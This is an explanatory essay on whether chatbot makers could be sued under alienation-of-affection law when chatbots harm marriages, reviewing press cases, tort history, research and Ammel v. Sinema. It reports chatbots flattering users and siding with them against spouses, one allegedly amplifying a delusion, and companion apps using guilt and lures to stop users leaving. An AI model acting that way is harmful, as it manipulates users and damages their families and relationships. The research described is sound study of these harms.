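# Could AI developers be liable when chatbots damage users' marriages and families?

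## Suing an outsider over a broken marriage, and how chatbots come in

Alienation of affection is a civil claim by a spouse against a third party whose wrongful conduct destroyed the love in the marriage. The spouse does not have to prove adultery. The defendant is usually the other spouse's lover, but spouses have also sued parents-in-law, clergy and therapists. Most American states abolished the claim long ago, but a handful still allow it. Some people now blame a chatbot for the end of their marriage, and the company behind the chatbot could, in principle, be the third party.

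An anonymous post that circulated on South Korean forums in July 2026 suggests how such a case might begin. A woman wrote that her husband had stopped talking to her after work, changed his phone passcode and laughed alone in the computer room. While he slept, she opened his phone and found conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. He had named it Jeongmin, got it to send him pictures of "her", and told it that it excited him and his wife did not. When she woke him, he told her not to make a fuss about some role-play and locked himself in his room. She wrote that she could have sued a mistress but could not sue a chatbot, and that she did not know what to do. *남편이 사람 아닌 것과 바람 났습니다…어떻게 받아들여야* (roughly, "My husband is having an affair with something that isn't human"), an article on the news site iNews24, reported the post and added that forum users disputed whether it was real (김, 2026).

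Whether or not her story is real, many people could end up in the same position. In *The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026), therapists advise Time magazine readers who found painful secrets in a partner's AI chats. Such a reader might sue the developer, which trains the AI model, or the deployer, which offers a product built on it to the public. The chatbot itself is software, with no money and no legal status as a person. Google is both developer and deployer of Gemini. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. A small companion app may run on another company's model, in which case there are two companies to consider suing. The wife is a non-user, meaning someone who suffers harm through another person's use of a chatbot. Children and parents can be non-users too.

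### Romantic partner, one-sided adviser, amplifier of false beliefs

Chatbots can damage a marriage in at least three ways, which press reports tend to group together. Some users treat the chatbot as a lover. Others ask it for advice about the marriage, tell it one side, and get agreement back. And some come to believe false things about a spouse, which the chatbot confirms and elaborates. The distinction matters because a court might well see the chatbot as a rival in the first case, a meddling relative in the second, and a dangerous product in the third.

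Romantic cases are the easiest to document because the users talk about their experiences. The New York Times described a woman it called Ayrin, who upgraded to a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription so that she could send about 30 messages an hour to a companion named Leo, and still wanted more. She felt jealous when Leo's messages described kissing an imaginary blonde called Amanda. Ayrin was married and living apart from her husband for a time, according to InsideHook's *Are AI Chatbots Changing How We Talk About Cheating?* Another user, Chris Smith, proposed to Sol, a persona he had set up in ChatGPT, while he lived with Sasha Cagle and their two-year-old. He told an interviewer he wasn't sure he could give Sol up. The Dallas Observer calls Smith a husband but later calls Cagle his partner. The difference matters legally because alienation of affection protects only marriages, so an unmarried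 partner has no claim, even after ten years together.

The effect of such an attachment on a marriage is harder to establish. In *People Are Starting to Get Divorced Because of Affairs With AI*, Landymore relays what the divorce lawyer Rebecca Palmer told Wired about a case her firm was handling, in which one spouse had spent money on a chatbot and given it bank details and social security numbers. This is a lawyer's summary of an open dispute, and it gives little indication of whether the marriage was sound before. 김 also reports that the head of an American online prenuptial service says clients keep asking her to write relationships with AI into their infidelity clauses.

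*ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, written by Dupré for the technology site Futurism, is the fullest collection of accounts of chatbots as advisers. Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key part in ending their marriages or long relationships, and reviewed chat logs, recordings and court records. The strongest single piece of evidence is an audio recording from a moving car, with a married couple in front and their small children behind. The driver complains about her wife to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks it to respond as if "a million therapists" were weighing in. ChatGPT replies that most marriage therapists would probably find the wife's behaviour unfair and emotionally harmful. It labels her request not to fight in front of the children "avoidance through boundaries". The recording captures both the one-sided prompts and the one-sided answers, but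 only the wife's account supports the claim that this happened regularly, often late at night and on speakerphone.

Other stories in the same article are not supported by recordings. A husband of nearly 15 years says his wife began having long conversations with ChatGPT about him one summer, that quarrels settled years before resurfaced, and that the marriage fell apart in about four weeks. When their ten-year-old texted them begging them not to divorce, he says, she asked ChatGPT to respond. He also concedes that the couple almost split up in 2023, which a defence lawyer would raise first. A woman says her ex-husband quoted ChatGPT against their marriage counsellor and then refused to see the counsellor again. Nearly all of Dupré's sources were in divorce proceedings against the person they described, often with custody at stake, and Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may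 really have been bad and the advice sound.

The mechanism is still plausible, and it does not require a malfunction. A chatbot works only from what the user types. A woman in Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI* who saw her former boyfriend's ChatGPT threads says that he "would only tell it the bad things". Chatbots also tend to agree with and flatter their users, which is known as sycophancy. The wife whose letter appears in The Irish Times' *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026) suspects her husband loves hearing that he is right, and she feels judged by the software. Even a user who is trying to be fair can encounter sycophancy. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter recorded a talk with her partner and uploaded the transcript. The chatbot's damning summary left her wondering whether she was carrying a burnout level of emotional labour,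 and it took another person to calm her down.

The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* mentions that the same reporter also found that ChatGPT defused some of the couple's disagreements. It also describes a journalist who had the app soften her angry messages and whose husband "melted" at one of them. Experiments and surveys are needed to measure how often chatbots help or hurt, but the press accounts do establish that this use is foreseeable. In a blog post that Dupré quotes, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user think it through rather than give an answer. After writing this, the company would struggle to argue that it did not foresee such questions.

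False beliefs are the rarest of the three in these reports and the most frightening. One man told Dupré that his wife had managed her bipolar disorder well for years until she started using ChatGPT for writing. She came to believe that she had reached a mystical entity inside it, stopped taking her medication, and followed him around the house reading out what it had generated about him. One evening she shoved him into a door and the police arrested her. Court records confirm the arrest, but only his account links it to ChatGPT. The danger also extends beyond spouses. A lawsuit in California alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a woman's stalker, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

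### Some legal vocabulary

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Each tort has elements, which are the facts a plaintiff must prove to win. A plaintiff who fails to prove even one of them loses.

Torts differ in the state of mind they require of the defendant. If a van driver hits a pedestrian on purpose, that is an intentional wrong. If he hits the pedestrian because he was reading a text message, it is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence also requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, a legal obligation to avoid carelessly harming that person or group. This requirement matters a lot for chatbots. Drivers clearly owe a duty to people on the road, but it is much less clear whether a software company owes one to its customer's wife. If the driver did everything right but the brakes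 failed because of a factory flaw, the manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody can show it was careless. This is strict liability, and it is one part of product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products.

Alienation of affection is an intentional tort, which is an obstacle to suing a company that released a chatbot to millions of people without any particular marriage in mind.

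The injured spouse has lost what the law calls consortium, which is the companionship, affection, help and sexual relations that spouses give each other. According to *Butterworth v. Jackson* (Thomson, 2026), an opinion of New Mexico's supreme court, the court in 1963 let spouses recover for lost consortium only when someone had interfered with it on purpose. If a careless stranger injured a husband, the damage to his marriage was "purely a coincidental result" and his wife could not recover for it. The court began allowing recovery in such physical injury cases in 1994 and abolished alienation of affection in 2026, almost exactly reversing its earlier position. A wife in New Mexico can now recover for lost companionship if a careless driver cripples her husband, but not if someone sets out to win him away from her.

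### From a servant's lost labour to a spouse's lost love

The claim began, roughly, as labour law. Roman law compensated a master who lost a servant's services, and English law adopted the idea in the thirteenth century. In 1349, after the Black Death had made workers scarce, England compelled people to work and let masters recover damages from anyone who enticed a servant away. Thomson recounts that a wife counted as a kind of servant to her husband, so he could also recover damages for the loss of her services, though she had no such right to his.

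By 1900 most American states had passed Married Women's Property Acts, which gave wives a legal existence of their own and removed the claim's original basis. Courts then had to drop the claim or find another reason for it, and they settled on preserving marriage. Since husband and wife share that interest equally, wives could now sue too. In New Mexico's first case, in 1923, a woman sued her father-in-law for interfering in her marriage. In its second, two years later, a wife sued her husband's parents. Because these defendants were in-laws rather than lovers, the cases may be a closer match than adultery cases for a chatbot that advises one spouse against the other.

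Alienation of affection is one of what lawyers call heart-balm claims, old claims for money over lost love or marriage. The most similar is criminal conversation, which despite its name is a civil claim, against a person who had sexual intercourse with the plaintiff's spouse. That claim cannot apply to a chatbot because software has no body. Two other heart-balm claims, seduction and breach of promise to marry, concern unmarried people.

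Early in the twentieth century, newspapers often reported that people were using heart-balm suits for blackmail, and legislatures responded. Indiana abolished all such suits in 1935 with "An Act to promote public morals", and 16 more states had followed by 1952. Most of the remaining states abolished them later, some by court decision. Critics say that suing an outsider over a broken marriage treats a spouse's love as property that can be stolen. Defenders answer that marriage deserves protection from outsiders.

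### Where a spouse can still sue

As of December 2026, five states still allow the claim: Hawaii, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Dakota and Utah. Lists usually also include New Mexico, but its supreme court abolished the claim, announcing the decision from the bench in August 2025 and publishing its reasons on 26 January 2026.

The couple in that case lived in Colorado, which forbids these suits, but the husband sued his wife's boyfriend in New Mexico because the boyfriend lived there. A ban in a couple's home state therefore may not prevent a suit elsewhere, though the court never decided which state's law should have applied. The wife joined the case to resist what she called burdensome and invasive demands for evidence, and the trial judge then ordered disclosure of all communications between her and the boyfriend. If the alleged interloper were a chatbot, an equivalent order would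 cover the spouse's entire chat history with it.

In the remaining five states, a spouse can still bring the claim against a human rival, but not necessarily against a company.

- North Carolina sees the most suits, by one estimate more than 200 a year. In September 2026 a judge there allowed a case against the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema to go forward, according to ABC News' *Judge clears lawsuit against Kyrsten Sinema under North Carolina's 'homewrecker' law* (2026).
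- South Dakota has the claim in its statutes. The text, as the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 181* (2012), a proposal to repeal it, sets it out, forbids the "abduction or enticement" of a husband from his wife, and also of a parent from a child. In 2018 the state's supreme court sent a husband's suit back to the trial court to put a figure on his loss, as SDPB's *SD Supreme Court* (2018) reported.
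- Mississippi came close to a debate on abolition and no closer. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2466* (2025) would have ended the claim that July, but the bill died on 4 February, by the record of BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker.
- Hawaii is the state with the thinnest evidence. The Federalist's *New Mexico And Utah Target ‘Homewrecker’ Laws* (2026), an opinion piece against abolition, counts it among the survivors and says suits there are rare.
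- Utah still has the claim, but not for long. The Utah Legislature's *Alienation of Affection Amendments* (2026) consist of one operative sentence, which abolishes it from 5 May 2027. The governor signed the act on 23 March 2026, according to the bill tracker of Better Utah.

In a small move the other way, eleven West Virginia delegates introduced the West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 4979* (2026) in January to bring back both alienation of affection and criminal conversation. In June, the state's supreme court upheld the dismissal of a woman's suit against a lawyer she accused of destroying her marriage through an affair with her then-husband (Dickerson, 2026, *Case against lawyer accused of ‘destroying’ marriage tossed*).

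The date Utah abolishes alienation of affection matters most to anyone hoping to bring the claim against a chatbot company. *Utah Legislature to consider abolishing 'alienation of affection' lawsuits this year* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that the original bill would take effect in May 2026, but the final act takes effect a year later. The act has no clause on suits already under way when the claim is abolished, so a spouse who files in the last months may first have to argue about whether her case can continue.

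## What experiments and surveys show about chatbots and couples

A spouse who sues over a broken marriage has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the loss, and a chatbot company would reply that the marriage was failing anyway. To test whether companion apps generally cause separations, a researcher could recruit several thousand couples who do not use chatbots, give the app to one partner in a randomly chosen half of them, and count separations over the next few years. Random assignment would spread the shaky marriages about evenly over both halves, so any large difference in separations would come from the app. Nobody seems to have run such a study, and an ethics board seems unlikely to approve one. Researchers have instead run short experiments, which give strong evidence of cause but mostly concern everyday quarrels. They have also surveyed people about their relationships, but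 only at a single moment, which makes it hard to tell whether chatbot use caused any problems they reported.

### Sycophancy and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens to a quarrel when a chatbot takes the user's side. They first measured how often 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, but the models still replied that the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

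The main measure behind those figures counts only replies that clearly approve or disapprove. On general advice questions, the median model gave such a reply to just 885 of 3,027 and otherwise avoided judging the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that they made models answer the Reddit test with only a verdict, so the models had to judge. In ordinary use, a chatbot could reply that both people had a point.

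In the experiment closest to a marital quarrel, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to one of two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right and about half a point (10%) less willing to take these steps than the other group.

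The effects were larger when people only imagined the quarrel. In two further experiments, a total of 1,605 people read a dilemma adapted from the Reddit forum and then a flattering or critical reply. Flattery raised their sense of being right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and cut their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote a message to the imaginary other person in the dispute, which gave some evidence of how they behaved. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, against 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

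In one of the two experiments, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The reply affected both groups' judgement about equally. So a friend who always took the husband's side might do as much damage as a chatbot. But a friend is not available at all hours, and probably tells him sometimes that he is being foolish.

In all these comparisons, one group heard they had behaved well and the other heard they had behaved badly, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people contrite rather than the flattering one making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also chose low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress, and screened out anyone who could not recall a quarrel very similar to one of four examples, such as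 excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. None of the four is specific to marriage.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the neutral chatbot that the earlier experiments lacked. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which a chatbot turns a husband against his wife by agreeing with him. It doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, since a man can feel more in the right without blaming his wife more, but it suggests that part of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot.

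The models have also changed. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs between March and August 2025. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, later examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which users sought personal guidance. Using an automatic classifier, it found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026). After changing the training, the company measured half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Opus 4.7 as from the earlier model, Opus 4.6. This evidence is not ideal, because the company graded its own product with its own classifier. Still, the rate evidently depends on how a developer trains its model, so a plaintiff would need to know which version her husband had used.

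### Three weeks of advice, and apps that resist a goodbye

Because a single conversation is a poor guide to the effects of months of nightly ones, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about topics such as relationships, careers and habits. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group.

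That difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the flattering-chatbot group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them, but came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues think this lowered their satisfaction. Their statistical analysis is consistent with that explanation, though satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The figures compare one chatbot with another, so they do not show whether having a flattering chatbot is worse than having none.

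Spouses may also be harder to displace than friends. In a separate experiment by the same team, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then predicted how a talk with someone close to them would go. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to have to work harder to be understood and felt less need to have the talk. Both effects were weaker when the person they had in mind was a romantic partner than when it was a friend or relative.

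*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the design of a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran on loneliness and dependence. The researchers paid participants $100 each and asked whether a chatbot with an engaging voice affected them differently from one with a neutral voice or one that only wrote text, and whether personal conversations had different effects from impersonal ones. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. Because the trial compares kinds of chatbot and conversation, it can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. None of the four measures is about a partner, so a participant could score well on all of them while their marriage was failing.

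Another worry is that companion apps keep users talking when they want to stop. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 1,200 times to six of the most popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. In 37% of cases, the app answered with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others tempted the user to stay with something such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

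De Freitas and colleagues call the 1,200 farewells real in their abstract, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. The replies are good evidence of what the apps did in 2025, but weaker evidence of how often human users would get such replies. In three sets of genuine conversations that the researchers checked, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, although the share passed half in the longest ones. The tactics would therefore reach heavy users most, and a spouse is most likely to notice heavy use. The researchers did not study how the extra minutes affected anyone else in the household, so in a lawsuit the study is more useful as evidence of how these companies behave than as evidence of harm to a marriage.

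### How many people with partners use romantic chatbots

In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Respondents rated how often they had chatted with an AI companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner", on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". About 15% answered "often", and another 34% had at least tried it. Just over 17% of married respondents answered "often", a higher share than among those who were dating.

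Those numbers are probably too high for young couples in general. Respondents came from existing online panels, and the quotas meant to make the sample resemble the country covered only sex, region and race. The final sample was 59% female, although the quota was 52%. The researchers didn't define "often" for respondents but, based on other surveys, believe it means at least once a month. They also cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28, single or not, had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

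These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* reports a counselling practice's survey in which 28% of Americans claimed an "intimate or romantic" relationship with an AI. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, asked about the broader use of language models for emotional or social purposes. The polling firm YouGov ran their survey in May 2026 and screened for adults who use the models this way. The Social Science Research Council's summary, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions*, puts these users at 27% of American adults online. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* says 31% of them had used the AI for advice on family issues, or about one online adult in twelve. If chatbots damage marriages, one-sided advice may well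 be involved more often than AI romance, though surveys have focused more on romance.

Secrecy is common among the young partnered users in *Secret Soulmates*. Three in ten of the regular users said their partner knew nothing about their use, and another quarter said their partner knew only in part. Among those hiding something, 69% said it mattered to them that their partner not find out the full extent. The report's numbers are not always consistent. The share of regular users who find it easier to talk to the AI about their feelings than to real people is 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text.

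Willoughby and colleagues compared everyone else with the 9% who often both chatted and role-played with a companion. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, the heavy users had a 28% chance of reporting a highly stable relationship, against 42% for the rest. They were also less likely to report good communication, 74% against 82%. But they were more likely to be highly satisfied with the relationship, 57% against 49%, and they reported slightly more sex with their partners. The researchers traced the extra satisfaction to physical intimacy and suggest that it may be fragile, because a companion lets people put off difficult conversations, though a company's lawyer would argue that the companion helps.

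The two institutes behind the report promote marriage and regard AI romance as "counterfeit". According to one of the report's headings, secret soulmates "decrease the stability" of relationships, but the text below it describes the direction of cause and effect as unclear.

### Unhappy partners may look for chatbots

People who use companion chatbots differ from people who don't, but they may have differed before they started, so the direction of causation is unclear. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 marriages are already in trouble, and that 40% of these will end in divorce, compared with 5% of the other 800. Suppose also that someone starts using a companion chatbot in 30% of the troubled marriages and 10% of the others, and that the chatbot has no effect on the marriage. Of the 140 marriages with a chatbot user, 28 (20%) will end in divorce, compared with 92 (about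 11%) of the 860 without one. Selection alone makes the divorce rate nearly twice as high among users.

Statistical adjustment can account for a couple's existing troubles only if the researcher measured them. Adjusting for age and education does not capture whether the couple had already stopped speaking. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) had the same limitation in studying friendships. It found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but they might have neglected their friends for the chatbot or turned to it because they had few friends.

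A better design compares the same people before and after they start using companion chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this with public Reddit posts, comparing users of companion forums with control groups. This method accounts for differences between people that stay fixed, such as a gloomy temperament. But if a marriage began to go wrong in the same month that the husband downloaded the app, the comparison could not show whether the app was the cause, which a court would have to decide. Some of the Reddit posts about AI romance in *Technically Love* (2026) are about emotional support, and others are about disrupted relationships with human partners and friends.

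### Chatbots that bring couples closer

The best evidence that chatbots can help couples comes from one that talks to both partners. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that leads a couple through a series of increasingly personal questions, and tested it on 36 couples. They randomly assigned each couple to one of three versions. The first only asked the questions. The second also encouraged each person to open up, in a warm tone and without pressure. The third did all this and also prompted each partner to respond supportively to what the other had said. The second and third versions both led to deeper disclosure, but only the third reliably increased how close the partners felt.

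The trial was very small, with thirty-six couples divided into three groups. Feeling closer after a guided conversation is also far from saving a marriage, just as reluctance to apologise is far from divorce. The design is still instructive because the chatbot hears both sides and directs each partner's attention to the other, the reverse of what the people Dupré interviewed complained about. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person at all. Those experiments can also count as evidence for chatbots, since the half of participants who got a critical one came away more willing to apologise. However, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

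### From an average to one marriage

As far as anyone knows, these experiments caused no divorces. Participants reported what they intended minutes after a chat, or how satisfied they felt after three weeks. For a chatbot to end a marriage, the reluctance to apologise would have to last until the user next saw his wife, change what he said to her, and recur often enough to damage the marriage. Each of those steps is plausible, but researchers have measured almost none of them. The reluctance can fade within hours or build up over a year of nightly chats, and three weeks is too short to tell which happens.

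Even a perfect study would not by itself show whether a chatbot damaged a particular marriage. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone became slightly less willing to apologise, or that one person in eight became much less willing and the rest did not change. Lawyers distinguish general causation, meaning that a thing can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, meaning that it caused this plaintiff's harm. Suppose a long trial found that companion apps raised the share of couples who separate within five years from 10% to 12%. Of every 12 users who separated, 10 would have done so anyway. If a wife who had separated had only this study as evidence, the chance that the app caused her separation would be about one in six. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the average alone would be enough only if the app more than doubled the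 risk. This calculation is crude, because an app might also hasten a separation that would have happened anyway.

A wife who sues would do better with evidence about her own marriage than with experiments. Chatbots leave an unusual amount of such evidence, because a chat history, if it survives, has every message in order, while an affair between two people happens largely in unrecorded conversation. The history could show whether the husband was already writing about leaving on the first day or began months later, after the chatbot had suggested it. His texts to his wife, a counsellor's notes and friends' recollections could show what the marriage was like before. In the South Korean case, it would help to know whether the husband went quiet before or after he named the chatbot Jeongmin. An expert could still cite the experiments at trial to show that the chatbot's replies were of a kind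 that can harden people's positions in a quarrel.

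## Ammel v. Sinema: what a spouse must prove

Heather Ammel, who lives in North Carolina, is suing the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema for alienating the affections of her husband Matthew, a guard on Sinema's security team. Sinema has acknowledged a romantic relationship with him. Her first defence was that North Carolina's courts have no power over her because she has no connection to the state (Cooper, 2026, *Judge clears a lawsuit against Kyrsten Sinema under North Carolina's 'homewrecker' law*). On 4 September 2026, Judge David Bragdon of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina rejected this defence in his order in *Ammel v. Sinema* (2026).

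Bragdon decided only that the court has jurisdiction, not that Sinema destroyed the marriage. He wrote that his findings of fact, including those about who was telling the truth, apply only to jurisdiction. But one test for jurisdiction is whether the defendant committed an intentional tort, so he had to compare the evidence with each element of alienation of affection.

A wife in North Carolina could not bring the same suit against a chatbot company, because a 2009 statute allows the claim only against a "natural person", meaning a human being. The state's model jury instruction, the UNC School of Government's *Alienation of Affection* (2025), cites the statute in a note. North Carolina is still the best place to see what a spouse must prove, because it has the most suits and its courts have dealt with cases that involved no sex. Anderson's *Court of Appeals holds that "heart balm" claims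 are not facially unconstitutional* explains that the state's Court of Appeals has also refused to strike down the claim as unconstitutional on its face.

### Nine messages

The Ammels married in 2010 and have three children. Matthew began working on Sinema's security team in 2022, after he retired from the army. In December 2023 he brought his wife to a concert in Las Vegas, where she met Sinema, and around then Sinema learned that he lived in North Carolina with his family. Both he and Sinema say they first had sex in California on 27 May 2024. They met again that summer and autumn in New York, Washington, Colorado and Arizona. The Ammels separated on 1 November 2024.

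None of those meetings took place in North Carolina. In her *Declaration of Kyrsten Sinema* (2026), Sinema said she had spent about four hours in the state during the whole period, for a campaign event in February 2023. Ammel therefore relied on messages. Sinema and Matthew wrote to each other on the app Signal, which both had set to delete messages after eight hours. Ammel testified she had seen nine messages from Sinema on her husband's phone while he was in North Carolina.

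Three of the messages were romantic or sexual. One was a picture of Sinema wrapped in a towel, her bare back bruised from cupping therapy. In another, Matthew wrote about having sex in the missionary position with the lights on, and Sinema answered "Boring!" The third arrived on the evening of 3 October 2024, after Matthew had spent the night at Sinema's house in Phoenix and flown home. Ammel's *Verified Complaint* (2025) quotes it as "I miss you. Putting my hand on your heart. I'll see you soon." Ammel opened it herself and wrote back to ask whether Sinema was having an affair with her husband. Sinema did not reply.

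The other six are harder to classify. Sinema offered to help Matthew with his mental health, and told him she wanted to intimidate only her opponents, not people she liked. She asked him to bring the drug MDMA on a work trip so she could guide him through a psychedelic experience, and to watch a Netflix documentary about it. In March she told him she was skipping the State of the Union address because the speaker was old and the laws he would be discussing were her own work. She also once wrote that she was on her way to see the band Depeche Mode.

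Sinema testified that she remembered sending only the October message. In her declaration, she denied sending a picture of herself in a towel and said that the "Boring!" exchange was about American troops and took place while Matthew was in Pennsylvania. Bragdon believed Ammel, partly because Ammel had admitted facts that hurt her own case. Sinema had contradicted parts of her declaration when she testified. In the declaration, for instance, she dated the October message about two weeks too late, to a time when she was in Paris or Utah.

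### A strained marriage can still be a loving one

A spouse who sues must prove that love existed in the marriage, that the other spouse lost that love, and that the defendant's malicious acts caused the loss.

Older decisions describe the first element as a happy marriage, and the state's supreme court still quotes that language. But under the model jury instruction, the marriage need not be perfect or free of discord, as long as there was some degree of love and affection, which a plaintiff can show through companionship, help, comfort or sex.

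There was discord in the Ammels' marriage. According to the complaint, Matthew had post-traumatic stress disorder, traumatic brain injuries and problems with drugs, and in the months after June 2024 he was telling his wife that they were divorcing. She texted him that Sinema was a "home wrecker" who had him in her web. She also told him that she loved him more than anything and would work on her own failings so that they could have a happy marriage. On 25 and 26 October they took an anniversary trip, had sex, and afterwards texted each other "I love you". They separated a week later.

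Bragdon found, mainly because of these texts, that Matthew and his wife still genuinely loved each other. Matthew had testified that the trip was not for their anniversary and that they did not have sex on it, but he had also admitted lying under oath in the couple's custody case, so the judge preferred his wife's account. Sinema argues that the marriage was clearly over by October and that Matthew had already found an apartment. A jury might agree with her. Warm messages after a weekend away are good evidence of affection, but people also send them when they are trying to save a marriage that is mostly over.

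To prove the second element, the plaintiff only has to show that the defendant diminished the spouse's love, not that the couple separated or divorced. In principle, a wife could sue while her husband was still living at home.

The instruction is more demanding on causation, which is part of the third element. The defendant's conduct must be the "controlling or effective" cause, though not necessarily the only one, and a reasonable person must have been able to foresee the result. Bragdon addressed this in one sentence, citing the couple's texts and Ammel's testimony. At trial, Sinema's lawyers could point to the husband's injuries, his drug use, his constant travel and the quarrels. The court decisions behind the instruction also require the defendant to have done something, so a woman who gave someone else's husband no encouragement is not liable merely because he falls in love with her.

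### Malice with and without sex

In *David Beavers v. John McMican* (2024), the North Carolina Supreme Court repeated what it called a loose definition of malice in these cases, "any intentional conduct that would probably affect the marital relationship". The defendant must act intentionally but need not intend to harm the marriage. A man who phones a married woman every night because he enjoys talking to her is acting intentionally, so a jury could find malice if the calls would probably affect her marriage.

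Under the UNC School of Government's somewhat different instruction, conduct is malicious if the defendant meant to damage the marriage or was recklessly indifferent to the likelihood of damaging it. A plaintiff can show this by proving that the defendant knew of the marriage and intentionally did something that would probably affect it. Not knowing that the person was married is a good defence, and a chatbot company might well raise it about many of its users.

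If the defendant had sex with the plaintiff's spouse before the separation, the law conclusively presumes malice. The defendant cannot rebut the presumption, even by proving that she wished the marriage well. Bragdon could therefore cover malice in half a sentence. In any case about a chatbot, the spouse would instead have to prove malice from the exchanges between the user and the software.

The closest precedent is *Fish v. Stetina* (Carpenter, 2025), a decision of the state's Court of Appeals. Wayne Stetina, a former Olympic cyclist who lived in California, met John Fish's wife through a cycling charity. In January 2016 they spoke on the phone 9 times, for 188 minutes. In March 2017 they spoke 138 times, for 2,234 minutes, or about 72 minutes a day. That July, a family location-sharing app showed Fish that his wife was at a hotel in Boone, North Carolina, and Stetina was there at the same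 time. The couple separated in August. She said that her calls with Stetina had been about the charity and that they did not start dating until 2018.

Fish had also sued for criminal conversation, but a trial judge threw out that claim. The Court of Appeals treated that ruling as establishing, for legal purposes, that Stetina and the wife had not had sex before the separation. The jury nonetheless awarded Fish $804,000 in compensatory damages and $500,000 in punitive damages, and the Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Carpenter wrote that a reasonable jury could find that the phone conversations and repeated visits were intentional conduct that would probably affect the marriage.

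Carpenter relied on the visits as well as the calls, so the case does not establish that conversation alone is enough. The jurors may also have suspected an affair. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Jury returns $1.3M verdict over 'alienation of affection'* (2023), which relies on Fish's lawyer, reports that he argued the pair had the inclination and opportunity for sex at two meetings. The trial judge did not tell the jury to consider whether they had sex, but he admitted the evidence about the hotel.

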